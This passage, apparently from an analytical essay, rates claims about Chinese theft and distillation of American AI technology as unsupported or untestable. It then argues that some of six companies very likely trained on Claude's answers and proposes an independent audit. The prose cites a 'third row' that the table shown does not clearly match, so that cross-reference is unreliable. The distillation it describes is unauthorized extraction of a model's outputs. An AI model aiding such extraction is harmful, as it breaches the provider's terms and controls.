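| Ding stole for the Chinese government | Unsupported | The judge found no evidence of it from the time of the theft |
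| Theft from American AI companies is routine (Gladstone) | Unsupported | The evidence concerned weak security |
| Key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party by June 2026 (Aschenbrenner) | Unsupported | No such leak is known |
| Distillation is the core of Chinese AI development | Unsupported | Nobody has published a measure of its contribution |
| Thieves may be getting algorithmic secrets (Amodei) | Not yet testable | Most such leaks would leave no trace |
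| The leak will be American security's greatest regret of the decade (Aschenbrenner) | Not yet testable | The decade isn't over |

The third row is close to confirmed. I put the chance that at least some of the six companies trained on Claude's answers well above 90 percent, because the accusers saw the requests arrive and the accused had strong reasons to make them. It isn't in the first category because all the evidence belongs to competitors or governments. Anthropic could change that by letting an independent auditor examine the account records and a random sample of the exchanges, which wouldn't expose its detection methods to the people it is trying to catch. The auditor could also estimate how many of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were distillation and how many came from engineers using Claude Code to write ordinary software, which, according to the September advisory, MiniMax was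 also doing.
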